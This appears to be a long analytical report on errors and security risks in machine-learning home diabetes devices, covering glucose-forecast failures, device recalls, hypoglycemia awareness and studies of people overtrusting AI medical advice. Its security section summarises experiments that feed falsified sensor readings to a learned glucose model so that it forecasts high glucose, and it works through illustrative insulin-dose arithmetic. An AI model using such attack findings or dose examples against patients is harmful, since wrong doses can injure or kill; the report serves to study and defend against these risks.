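A model with low average error can still fail to warn of hypoglycemia in time. Namazi and Shakeri defined an episode of hypoglycemia as three readings in a row below 70 mg/dL, and they required a warning at least 15 minutes ahead. They tuned each model to give about two false alarms per patient per day. The models' average detection rate was 67.6% for most episodes, but only 49.5% for those that began within 30 minutes after an insulin bolus. In the trial with children aged two to five, the best model caught about half of all episodes and 27% of those after a bolus. The warnings were therefore least reliable soon after a bolus, when bolus stacking can make hypoglycemia more likely.

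The models did even worse at predicting the effect of changing the insulin dose. Namazi and Shakeri tested this on simulated patients, since nobody could safely give real patients several different doses at the same moment. When the background insulin changed, several models got the direction of the glucose change wrong more than 90% of the time.

The training data is the likely cause. Automated pumps give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so large doses and high glucose appear together in the records. A model can learn from this that insulin raises glucose. Its forecasts will still be fairly accurate as long as the pump behaves as it did in the training data. But if a system used the model to choose a dose, it could recommend more insulin for someone whose glucose was already falling.

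DLinear, one of the models in the test, can't take insulin into account when it forecasts glucose, yet it gave the best low-glucose warnings in two of the four trials. A developer could truthfully advertise its warnings as good, but this wouldn't show whether the model was safe to use for dosing.

### Causes that are common at home

Everyday use at home causes errors that laboratory tests may miss. Lying on a glucose sensor during sleep can cause a falsely low reading because the pressure squeezes the tissue around the sensor. Medicines and supplements can cause falsely high readings, as high doses of acetaminophen do in some models and vitamin C does in others.

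If a patient forgets to enter a meal, the model may forecast steady glucose when it is about to rise. The patient may see the rise and take a correction dose, then remember the meal and enter it late. Unless the dose calculator accounts for the correction insulin that is still active, the patient takes insulin twice for the same food.

Exercise can make a dose wrong even when the glucose reading is accurate and the app's settings are normally right for the patient. Suppose the sensor correctly reads 180 mg/dL, and the calculator recommends 1.4 units of insulin to bring the patient down to the target of 110. If a long run has increased the effect of one unit from 50 to 80 mg/dL, the patient ends up at 68 instead. Illness often makes the usual dose too small, because stress hormones make insulin less effective.

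Patients and sensors also change after developers train a model, a problem known as data drift. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that warns of glucose below 70 mg/dL within the next hour. The study used about six months of sensor readings from each of 225 adults with type 1 diabetes, and held back a quarter of the patients for testing.

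On the unaltered test data, the model scored 0.946 on AUROC, a common summary measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Even with this high score, most of its warnings would be false, because lows are rare. About 47 of every 1,000 readings came before a low. At its standard setting, the model would catch about 42 of these and give a false warning on about 148 of the others.

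The researchers then added 20 mg/dL to every sensor reading, as a badly calibrated sensor might. The AUROC barely changed, but the model missed significantly more lows. A developer who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed the problem. Random noise of just 5% made glucose appear to drop suddenly, and the model gave more false warnings.

Changes in behavior also affected the model's accuracy. Some people deliberately let their glucose run high before a busy day to avoid a low, and the model missed more lows during such periods of high glucose. But its performance declined only slightly over the 150 days after training. The study simulated the sensor changes and used an older type of sensor, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current products. Software can look for changes in sensors or behavior while a device is in use.

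### What accident reports show

FDA's MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Researchers who searched it for ML-enabled products found 266 safety events from 2015 to October 2021, involving 25 devices:

| Result | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard that could have caused harm | 175 | 66% |
| Harm to a patient | 43 | 16% |
| Device failure without consequences | 24 | 9% |
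| Near miss, where someone stepped in | 11 | 4% |
| Disruption to care, such as a rescheduled test | 8 | 3% |
| Complaint | 5 | 2% |

The study's abstract swaps two of these figures, giving 9% for disruption to care and 3% for events without consequences. The counts in the study's results support the figures in the table.

A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Problems with acquiring data accounted for 218 reports, or 82%, but in 203 of these the device failed to capture any data, for example because it stopped in the middle of a scan. Only 15 reports involved data that contained errors, and another 25 involved errors by the algorithm. Together, these make up about 15% of the reports. Silent errors are probably more common than that, because people can report only the problems they notice.

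Of the 248 events caused by device problems, 33 (13%) harmed a patient, compared with 10 of the 18 (56%) caused by use problems. Events caused by use problems were therefore about four times as likely to harm a patient. Eighteen events is a small number, though, and users may have little reason to report a mistake that hurt nobody.

Five of the use problems involved people who were having a heart attack and got a normal heart rhythm result from a consumer heart monitor. One reported delaying emergency care because of the result. The device detects certain rhythm disorders but can't detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. Heart rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, so the output may have been correct, but patients could still come to harm by taking it to mean that their heart was fine. Better design might have prevented such events, even though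 they are counted as use problems.

The study provides little evidence about diabetes care at home. Only five events involved drug-dose calculators. In one, the software recommended both insulin and carbohydrate, but a clinician gave the patient only the insulin, and the patient's glucose fell too low. The researchers excluded ordinary glucose meters and sensors, even those that send readings to machine-learning software, because the devices themselves do not contain machine learning.

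### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

A recent sensor recall shows how much harm this excluded equipment can cause. On November 24, 2025, Abbott wrote to customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings below the patient's true glucose. Abbott (2025) said internal testing had identified the problem, which came from one of several production lines. That line had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used.

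FDA published an early alert on December 2. According to the copy in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide by November 14, with 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths in the United States. By January 7, 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. FDA classified the recall as Class I on February 4. The injuries and deaths were reported as associated with the fault, which does not prove that the sensor caused each one.

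A falsely low reading can lead patients to eat carbohydrates they don't need, or to skip or delay insulin. In the dosing example, a patient with a true glucose of 250 needs (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units of insulin, but if the sensor shows 90, the calculator recommends none. One missed correction dose rarely does serious damage, but the FDA warned about false readings "over an extended period", which could lead a patient to skip several doses in a row.

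Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, which relays reporting by NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to the emergency room several times because her sensor kept warning of low glucose. A fingerstick at the hospital showed that her level was normal. The article also reports that the son of a man with type 2 diabetes sued Abbott, alleging that false readings led to his father's death.

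Abbott told customers to check their sensors' serial numbers online and discard any affected sensors. It also advised them to use a blood glucose meter when readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. But Abbott sells these sensors as a replacement for most fingerstick tests, so many patients would have had no routine second measurement to reveal the error.

This was a sensor fault. Abbott said that its apps and readers were unaffected, and the notices do not mention any error by a learned model. But a model that received the false readings would be working from wrong data. In the experiment by Leung and colleagues, the current reading and its rate of change had by far the most influence on the model's warnings, so a falsely low reading would tend to produce a false warning of low glucose. A system that adjusts its dosing settings from weeks of past data might reduce the patient's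 insulin after two weeks of false lows, and the smaller doses could continue after the patient had replaced the sensor.

### A false all-clear from a smartwatch

The Libre 3 sensors failed because of a manufacturing fault, but a device can also miss a serious condition while working as its maker intended. FDA (2025) cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature for use without a prescription by adults aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure. A light sensor in the watch records how blood flow changes with each heartbeat, and a machine-learning model scores the recordings for signs of hypertension. After each 30-day period, the software averages the scores and notifies the wearer if the average is above a threshold, but it never shows a blood pressure reading.

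Apple (2025) tested the feature against home blood pressure cuffs in 1,863 people. The feature notified 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It sent no notification to 92.3% of the people without hypertension, which is its specificity. Sensitivity was higher for stage 2 hypertension, the more severe form, but 130 of the 281 people with stage 2 still got no notification.

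The sensitivity is low partly because Apple set the threshold to keep false alarms rare. A lower threshold would have caught more people with hypertension but also alarmed more people without it. There is a good case for Apple's choice in a feature that runs on millions of watches, but the wearer bears the risk of wrongly taking the lack of a notification to mean they don't have hypertension.

University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis of how much a wearer can learn from a smartwatch's hypertension notifications. About 45% of adults aged 60 and over with no known hypertension have the condition. Receiving a notification raises that probability to 81%, but not receiving one lowers it only to 34%. Among adults under 30, not receiving a notification lowers the probability from 14% to 10%.

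The figure for older adults follows from Apple's results. Of 1,000 older adults, about 450 have hypertension, and the watch misses about 265 of them. It also sends no notification to about 508 of the 550 who don't have hypertension. So about 773 people get no notification, and 265 of them, or 34%, have hypertension.

FDA's clearance states that people who get no notification may still have hypertension, and Apple reminds users of this when they set up the feature. The researchers behind the analysis still worry that false reassurance could keep some people from having their blood pressure measured. In an accompanying editorial, quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, other experts point out that doctors expect a screening test to be good at ruling out a disease.

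High blood pressure usually does its damage over years, so someone whose hypertension the watch misses has time to discover it with an ordinary cuff. University of Utah Health cites guidelines that recommend a check every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. A miss by the watch does little harm to someone who keeps to that schedule.

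## The patient as the only checker

A person who takes insulin because of a wrong reading has little time to discover the mistake, and at home there is often nobody else looking at the number. Elnawawy and colleagues concluded that errors are much harder to detect there, but they did not spell out their reasoning. The argument probably runs like this:

1. To notice that a device is wrong, a person needs evidence that the same fault hasn't corrupted.
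2. At home, this evidence can come from symptoms, a fingerstick test, an alarm or another person.
3. Each of these can be missing just when the patient needs it.
4. In a hospital, staff supply at least one of them on a schedule, whether or not the patient asks.

If all four steps hold, more errors will go unnoticed at home.

The first step is nearly right. Some errors are obvious from the reading itself, such as a jump from 110 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes, but a wrong number that is believable is not. Another part of the same system can also provide evidence of an error. For example, a glucose sensor can show that a pump has stopped delivering insulin, because the two usually fail separately. The fourth step is only partly right, since hospital staff who follow the current guidance have no fixed reason to test a sensor reading of 210 mg/dL on the third day.

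The argument depends mostly on the third step, and in particular on whether the checks fail at the same time. Whatever share of errors each one catches, several weak checks add up to a strong one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that symptoms, a fingerstick, an alarm and a relative each catch half of all dangerous errors (an invented figure) and fail independently. Only one error in 16 would get past all four (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). But a sleeping patient may not feel symptoms and won't test, and an alarm that depends on a faulty sensor stays silent. If the relative is asleep too, every error gets through.

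### Who feels a low coming

Low glucose produces its own warning signs in most people. *The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes* (Berry, Liarakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. At about 70 mg/dL, the body starts to release hormones that raise glucose. Shaking, sweating and similar symptoms begin at about 60 mg/dL, and confusion and other signs that the brain is short of glucose begin at about 50 mg/dL.

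The faulty sensor in the earlier dosing example read 80 mg/dL too high. When the patient's true glucose is 60, that sensor shows 140, and shaking hands are the only sign of trouble. A patient who takes the shaking seriously and does a fingerstick will find the error. At 50, the same patient may be too confused to do one. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it drops from 60 to 50 in five minutes.

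Some people lose these warnings. In impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, repeated lows dull the body's response so much that thinking suffers before shaking or sweating starts. According to Berry and colleagues, the condition makes severe lows about six times as frequent in type 1 diabetes and 17 times as frequent in insulin-treated type 2 diabetes.

The traditional estimate for impaired awareness of hypoglycemia in people with type 1 diabetes was about 25%, but most studies since 2020 put it between 15% and 18%. Baxter, Baillie and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-sectional questionnaire study*, found it in 17.5% of 189 adults at an Edinburgh clinic, and *Protective and risk factors of impaired awareness of hypoglycemia* reports 19.1% in a group of 288. Figures from the T1D Exchange, a US registry, are higher. *Development and validation of fear of hypoglycemia screener* reports 33.4% among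 592 adults from that registry, although about 72% of them wore a sensor. For people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, recent estimates range from 9.7% to 13.7%.

The estimates vary partly because studies use different questionnaires. On the Gold score, one of the most common, people rate from 1 to 7 whether they know when a low is starting, and a rating of 4 or more counts as impaired awareness. In one study that Berry and colleagues cite, 19% of participants had impaired awareness by the Gold score and 61% by another questionnaire. Any single percentage is therefore rough, but even the lower estimates mean that about one in six people with type 1 diabetes cannot rely on symptoms.

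Impaired awareness of low blood sugar also makes it harder for patients to notice a falsely low reading. If a sensor wrongly shows 55 mg/dL, someone with normal awareness may notice that they feel fine and test before eating, but someone who often feels fine at 55 has no reason to doubt the reading.

Low glucose can also disable the person who has to respond to it. Doctors define a severe low as one that leaves the patient too impaired to recover without someone else's help. The rate of severe lows therefore roughly measures how often patients couldn't rescue themselves, whether or not a device had failed. In recent studies, between 6% and 20% of people with type 1 diabetes reported at least one severe low in the previous year. Some people probably don't report them all. Reported severe lows fell by 55% after driving laws changed in the European Union, presumably because drivers feared losing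 their licenses.

High glucose causes vaguer symptoms than low glucose. Thirst, tiredness and frequent urination build up slowly and have many other causes, and a person at 220 mg/dL may feel nothing unusual.

### What a fingerstick can reveal

Early glucose sensors needed regular fingersticks for calibration, so users compared the sensor's reading with the fingerstick result even when they didn't suspect a problem. Many newer sensors come calibrated from the factory. In December 2016, FDA also approved the Dexcom G5 as the first sensor in the United States that patients could use to choose insulin doses without a confirming fingerstick. Since then, many patients have had no routine reason to compare the two readings.

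For most users, dosing from the sensor without a meter check may do little harm. In *REPLACE-BG*, Aleppo, Ruedy and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 226 adults with type 1 diabetes to dose from the sensor alone or to confirm its readings with a meter. Over 26 weeks, the two groups spent almost the same share of time in the target glucose range, 63% and 65%. But the participants had well-controlled diabetes and a low risk of severe low blood sugar, so the result may not hold for people who have trouble sensing when their blood sugar is low. The trial was also too small to show what happens when a rare manufacturing fault affects a batch of sensors.

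Manufacturers usually keep the fingerstick as a backup for readings that don't match the patient's symptoms or expectations, which is what Abbott advised in the Libre 3 recall. How well the advice works depends on the error:

| Situation | Would symptoms prompt a test? | Would a fingerstick reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows 130, true glucose is 50, patient is awake and has normal awareness | Probably | Yes |
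| Same error, but the patient is asleep or has impaired awareness | Probably not | Yes, if someone did the test |
| Sensor shows 210, true glucose is 160 | Probably not | Yes |
| Sensor shows 60, true glucose is 150 | Perhaps, if the patient notices feeling well | Yes |
| Sensor is right, but the model's 60-minute forecast is wrong | No | No |
| Sensor is right, but the app's settings recommend too much insulin | Not until glucose falls | Not before the dose |

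In the second and third rows, the meter would reveal the error, but the patient has no reason to use it. Under the advice, people check for an error once they suspect one. A reading of 210 instead of 160 could lead to more than a unit of unnecessary insulin in the earlier hospital example, and patients usually can't feel the difference between the two levels.

The last two rows matter most for machine learning. A fingerstick measures current glucose, so it can check the number that goes into a model but not a forecast for an hour later. When choosing a dose, the patient can't feel or measure anything that would directly show the forecast is wrong. Patients can compare forecasts with later readings, and after a few weeks they may learn that the app's forecasts tend to be too high after breakfast. That helps with later doses, but by then they have already taken insulin based on the earlier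 forecasts.

### Alarms in place of symptoms

A sensor alarm can wake a sleeping patient or warn someone who no longer feels lows. Trials have found a large benefit. *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) describes HypoDE, a six-month trial at 12 German practices. The participants had type 1 diabetes and either impaired awareness or a severe low in the previous year. Those with a real-time sensor had about a third as many severe lows as those who relied on fingersticks. In another trial, IN CONTROL, 52 people with impaired awareness used both methods in turn. They had 14 severe lows with the sensor and 34 with fingersticks.

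Results from ordinary care look even better. In a Belgian study of 4,441 adults, the rate of severe lows among those with impaired awareness fell from 862 per 100 patient-years before they got a sensor to 119 in the year after. Before-and-after comparisons can exaggerate the benefit, because people may get a sensor after an unusually bad year.

These studies measured how well sensors protect people from low blood sugar, not how well people detect sensor errors. Protection can improve while error detection gets worse. Someone who relies on the alarm instead of symptoms is safer as long as the sensor works, but if it reads too high, neither the alarm nor the symptoms will warn them.

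Wearing a sensor might restore some natural awareness of low glucose, because avoiding lows allows the body's responses to recover. In a review of 3,291 people who started using FreeStyle Libre sensors, the share with impaired awareness fell from 28.1% to 18.1%. But people rated their own awareness on the Gold score, and some may have reported knowing when a low was starting because their phone alerted them. A laboratory study avoided this problem by lowering the glucose of 11 people with long-standing diabetes and measuring their bodies' response. After 18 months with a sensor, they released more glucose in response than before, though still less than people without diabetes.

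Patients may also develop alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore, silence or respond slowly to alarms after too many false or unhelpful ones. Namazi and Shakeri allowed their research models two false warnings per patient per day, or about 730 a year. Commercial alarms may produce fewer false warnings, but a patient who has learned to expect false alarms may go back to sleep when a real one sounds.

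Patients also choose how to respond. In a study cited in Berry and Liarakos's review, some people continued to have severe lows despite alarms and automated pumps, partly because they were determined to avoid high glucose. In the T1D Exchange registry, 10.8% of sensor users reported more than one severe low in the past year.

Another person can step in when the patient doesn't respond. A partner may notice slurred speech, and parents can follow a child's readings on their own phones. Sharing readings helps when the patient misses an alarm, but if a reading is wrong, a relative who sees only the app sees the same wrong number. A relative in the room can also judge how the patient looks and do a fingerstick. However, many adults live alone, and others may live with someone who is asleep or at work when they need help.

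### When messages and alarms fail

Three Class I recalls from 2026 show other ways home checks can fail. One involves fingerstick meters, which patients are supposed to use when a sensor seems wrong.

Trividia Health's TRUE METRIX meters display the same error code, E-5, when the patient's glucose is above 600 mg/dL, which is an emergency, and when there is a problem with the test strip, according to FDA's *Blood Glucose Monitor Recall* (2026). If the strip is the problem, the true glucose could be high, normal or low. A patient who wrongly assumes a bad strip may delay urgent treatment, and one who wrongly assumes very high glucose may take insulin when their glucose is already low. By January 16, 2026, Trividia had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with this issue.

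The meter shows E-5 both for strip errors and for glucose levels above 600, and strip errors are probably much more common. A patient who has seen E-5 several times and fixed it each time with a new strip would have good reason to expect another bad strip. They could therefore mistake an emergency for a strip error even when the meter is measuring accurately.

FDA's later safety communication, *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026), attributes the problem to the design of the code in the software and to the user instructions. It advises all users to switch to another way of testing if they can, but to keep using the meter until they have one. It also advises anyone who sees E-5 and has symptoms of high or low glucose to contact their health care provider immediately. The safest interpretation of the code therefore depends on symptoms and a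 professional, either of which the patient may lack. Stores also sold the meters under their own brand names, so some owners may not have recognized their meter in news of the recall.

In the Tandem Mobi recall described earlier, which Newsroom America links to 1,248 serious injuries, the pump stopped delivering insulin when it gave a false blockage alarm. Stopping does little extra harm when the blockage is real, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway. But when the alarm is false, stopping cuts off insulin that was getting through, and a patient who sleeps through the alarm goes without it until morning.

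A different Tandem recall involved faulty speakers in some t:slim X2 pumps. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), an automatic copy of the agency's records, dates the recall to September 2025. The speaker fault could stop the pump, interrupting treatment, and also prevent the audible alerts that would warn the patient.

FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) reports that some Omnipod 5 pods, the disposable pumps that patients stick to their skin, had a small tear in the internal tubing. Insulin could leak inside the pod instead of entering the body, and the leak could go unnoticed. In severe cases, a lack of insulin leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid. Insulet, the manufacturer, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by April 17.

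Two alarms might sound when an Omnipod 5 pod leaked insulin, but neither detected the leak directly. According to FDA's enforcement report, reproduced in itsrecalled.pages.dev's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod 5 Pods* (2026), the first sounded only if enough insulin leaked to short-circuit the electronics. The second sounded if glucose stayed high after the system had given the maximum automatic insulin allowed. FDA told users of affected pods they "should not rely only on alarms".

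The leak didn't affect the glucose sensor, so patients could still see that their glucose was rising and not responding to insulin. But they had to work out why, since a large meal or an infection can look much the same. The app's records could also mislead them. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 250 needs 2.8 units to reach 110. If 2 units from an earlier dose leaked into the pod but the software still counts them as active, a calculator that subtracts active insulin will recommend only 0.8 units.

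Replacing the pod is a sensible response to unexplained high glucose, but a new pod from the same box may have the same defect. FDA warned that the risk increased if users applied more than one affected pod in a row. A patient who replaced the pod and saw no improvement might wrongly rule out the pod as the cause.

All of these were faults in hardware or conventional software, so they don't measure the error rate of machine learning. The injury counts can't be used to compare the three products either, because the notices don't say how many people used each device or how many faults patients caught in time. The recalls also count against one part of the argument, because many of these patients had a working sensor or an audible alarm, and the problem was often interpreting a signal or responding to it rather than lacking one. A learned model could cause the same difficulty if its app showed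 one warning for several causes or stopped giving advice without explaining why.

### How lay people use monitors and judge advice

Reading a monitor correctly requires skills that designers may take for granted. Reyes, Larée and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices*, asked 13 volunteers to operate a hospital monitor that measures five vital signs, including heart rate and blood oxygen. Hospitals often pass on older equipment that ends up in homes, so the test was realistic. After a training session, each volunteer did 26 tasks, such as connecting a sensor or setting an alarm for when breathing stops, and thought aloud while a researcher took notes.

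The volunteers misunderstood technical terms and skipped instructions that would have answered their questions. Some couldn't tell whether they had set the alarm loud enough, because the monitor had no way to test it. One chose a high number to be safe. A professional might have known from experience what the number meant, and in a hospital someone else would probably have set it.

The study was small and was designed to find the kinds of problems people have. The researchers stopped recruiting when further sessions revealed little new, so the results can't show how often lay users make dangerous mistakes. The monitor was also a hospital model without machine learning, and a device designed for patients should be easier to use.

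Research on wrong AI advice gives less direct evidence. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people without medical training rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers. A language model had written the others, and physicians had sorted those by accuracy. The participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

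*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 participants in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone. Participants using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a source of their own choice. Some participants left important details out of what they told the chatbot, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from the several it gave.

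Neither experiment reproduces the situation of a person with diabetes. The participants judged text about unfamiliar or imaginary problems, with no symptoms or meter readings to check it against. The studies are more relevant to patients who are newly diagnosed, or whose app explains a bad recommendation in fluent, confident language, than to experienced patients. Even medical training doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI advice, as the experiments with clinicians showed.

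### The case for patients and automation

The best reply to the detection argument is that patients know their own patterns and can check their glucose far more often than any nurse or clinic can.

Patients who use automated insulin delivery (AID) also tend to have better glucose control. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested the Control-IQ system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without full automation. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia, and one person in the automated group had ketoacidosis.

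This is strong evidence that automation can help people manage their diabetes at home, but weaker evidence that they can catch its errors. An algorithm that makes thousands of small, useful adjustments can improve average glucose even if its users miss every serious fault. The participants also had training and a research team to call, and 168 people over six months are too few to measure rare failures. Most automated insulin delivery systems of that generation did not use machine learning.

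A larger study suggests that good average control can coexist with failures that patients don't catch in time. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges et al., 2025) compared nearly 14,000 children and young people in a mainly German and Austrian registry who used insulin pumps with or without automation. Glucose was in the target range 64% of the time for those with automated systems and 52% for the others, and the two groups had similar rates of severe lows. But ketoacidosis was more common with automation, at about 1.7 cases per 100 patient-years, compared with about 1.0 without it.

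The researchers did not assign the treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, families who had trouble managing diabetes may have been more likely to choose an automated system. But there is also a plausible mechanism. When insulin stops reaching the body, an automated pump responds to the rising glucose by trying to deliver more. Users who are used to the system correcting high readings may wait for it to do so again, losing hours in which they could have changed the pump's tubing or injected insulin by hand.

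## Why home devices are harder to secure

Safety engineering protects patients from accidents, such as the pump leaks, false alarms and faulty sensors described so far. Security protects them from adversaries, who deliberately read, alter or block a system's data. A falsified reading can cause the same overdose as a broken sensor.

Errors caused by an attack can be harder to notice than accidental ones, because an attacker can choose a believable number and send it at night, when the patient is likely to be asleep. A broken sensor may show an absurd number, or fail during the day when the patient is alert and has company.

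### Errors that look normal

Suppose an attacker makes every sensor reading 20 mg/dL too high. If one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110, a patient at 110 sees 130 and takes 0.4 units, which brings them down to 90. A reading of 130 doesn't look suspicious, and even a nurse who compared it with a blood test would find a gap within the 20% that the hospital guidance allows. But a low-glucose alarm set at 70 would not sound until the patient's true level fell to 50, where confusion begins.

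The safeguards in current insulin pumps mostly rely on fixed limits, according to *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025). Pumps have a maximum dose, and some suspend insulin when glucose falls below a set level. These limits stop gross errors, but not a dose that is normal for most people and harmful to one patient at a particular moment. Niu and Lam cite research on attacks that use such doses, and an experiment in which errors of about 1 mg/dL, chosen to exploit a learned insulin controller, caused severe harm over time. Accidental errors that small would hardly matter. The attacker in the experiment needed detailed knowledge of the model, which would be hard to get for a commercial product.

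An attacker can also defeat several checks at once. In the earlier illustration, four independent checks each caught half of all dangerous errors, so only one error in 16 got past them all. If the alarm and a relative's shared view both depend on the patient's phone, someone who controls the phone can silence the alarm and show the relative false readings. That leaves only symptoms and a fingerstick, so one error in four gets through, and more at night. A meter with its own screen helps because an attacker who controls the phone doesn't automatically control the meter.

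### What the 2024 experiment found

Elnawawy and colleagues tested how much false readings could distort a glucose forecast. Advisor Pro's algorithm is confidential, so they used the public Rubin-Falcone model and its data from six patients. They attacked seven versions of the model, of which six were each trained on a single patient and one on all six.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could alter only the CGM readings. The attacker could see the patient's meals and insulin doses but didn't know how the model worked inside. The aim was to make the model forecast high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low, since the system might then recommend insulin. The researchers kept every false reading between the threshold for high glucose (125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, 180 after a meal) and 499, the highest value in the data.

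The table shows how often the model misclassified normal or low glucose as high:

| True glucose | Threshold for "high" | Most resistant patient | Least resistant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 (fasting) | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | 180 (after a meal) | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | 125 (fasting) | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | 180 (after a meal) | 28.0% | 100% |

The same patient was the least resistant in every row, but the most resistant patient differed between normal and low glucose. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that richer records made some patients' models harder to mislead, but six patients are too few to settle this.

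The percentages refer to forecasts that the attack made wrong, not to overdoses. The researchers used recorded data and assumed that an attacker had gained access to the readings. They did not attack a real sensor or app, and nobody received a dose.

Some of the wrong forecasts might not have led patients to take any insulin. With the dosing settings above, the dose for a forecast of 125 is (125 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.3 units, which would lower the patient's glucose by about 15 mg/dL. Many patients would take nothing, because 125 is well inside the usual target range of 70 to 180. The dose for a forecast of 180 is 1.4 units, which could kill a patient whose true glucose was 60. The after-meal results are therefore more worrying than the fasting ones, even though the percentages are lower.

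The experiment also doesn't show that machine learning was the weak point. Every false reading was above the threshold, and a sound model should forecast high glucose when it receives high readings. A plain bolus calculator would have made the same mistake with the same numbers, and Elnawawy and colleagues didn't test one for comparison. One patient's model resisted 72% of the after-meal attacks when glucose was low, which is perhaps more surprising than the attacks that succeeded. The researchers also don't describe any limit on how suddenly the false readings could depart from the true ones. A patient who saw a jump from 60 to 180 in five minutes might well check it with a fingerstick.

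### The argument about homes

The experiment took access to the readings for granted, so it can't show whether an attacker would find access easier in a home than in a hospital. On that point, Elnawawy and colleagues offered mainly their inference about security budgets. A fuller argument, which draws on their other observations and on later research, has six premises:

- Patients assemble their systems from several companies' parts.
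- No company can test every combination before sale.
- Home phones and networks vary, and they grow old.
- Nobody in the household has security training or a security budget.
- Updates depend on the patient.
- Nobody investigates when something odd happens.

### Parts, phones and networks

Many patients assemble their own systems. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, Advisor Pro works with nine CGM models and every approved fingerstick meter. The twiist pump system, which FDA approved in 2025, combines one company's pump with another's dosing algorithm and a third company's sensor. Mitra and colleagues describe how FDA encourages such combinations through a framework for interchangeable pumps, sensors and controllers. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, contrast this with cars and industrial equipment, where a single manufacturer typically designs both the device and its cloud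 software.

But hospitals and clinics mix parts too. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, takes its images from another company's camera. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known weaknesses in the camera itself, but found several in Windows 7, which ran on the computer that came with it. They found known weaknesses in the connected equipment of nine products, all of which list medical practitioners as their users. They found none for the three products with patients among their users, and One Drop didn't use other companies' equipment at all. This is weak evidence that home products are safer, because the researchers weren't trying to compile a full list. A year later, Mitra and colleagues named several places where d-Nav might have weaknesses, including a compatible glucose meter, the Wi-Fi connection and the Android phone.

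The number of possible combinations of devices and software makes testing difficult. If an app supports nine sensors, 20 phone models, three versions of the operating system and four pumps (only the nine is a real figure), there are 2,160 combinations. Testing each part separately can miss dangers that arise only when flaws combine. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a glucose meter whose readings an attacker can change and a phone whose data an attacker can only read. The phone's flaw looks minor by itself, but the attacker could use it to see when the patient last ate and took insulin, which makes it easier to invent believable readings.

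Instead of testing all 2,160 combinations, a manufacturer can support fewer devices, or require every part to meet the same security standard and reject data from parts that don't. Supporting fewer devices gives patients less choice, and they may prefer a particular sensor or have insurance that covers only one.

Home equipment also ages, and its condition varies between households. Software that runs on the patient's own phone or computer is exposed to that machine's weaknesses, and Elnawawy and colleagues consider it more vulnerable than software bundled with its own hardware. Mitra and colleagues worked through a scenario for d-Nav that began with a home router whose owner had never installed a fix for a known flaw. A manufacturer can require a recent phone but usually can't inspect the router.

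Old equipment is a problem in clinics too, and a patient's phone may well be newer than the computer beside a clinic's camera. Elnawawy and colleagues note that medical devices typically don't receive routine security updates, and that the vendor left one of the flaws in Windows 7 unfixed because it assumed most users would move to Windows 10.

### Who looks after the system

According to Niu and Lam, user manuals for automated insulin systems make patients mainly responsible for monitoring and securing their devices. They call this unrealistic, especially during sleep. Continuous glucose monitoring systems often lack a live display of their own, so patients can't compare what the sensor measured with what the controlling device received.

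Most households lack a hospital's security training and budget, but this alone doesn't show that their devices are less protected. A hospital's security budget has to cover thousands of devices, many users and a large network, so a bigger total doesn't guarantee better protection for each device. Phone makers, cloud companies and device manufacturers also spend money on security that protects patients at home. Hallajiyan and colleagues write that patients and the healthcare providers who connect these systems both lack security expertise.

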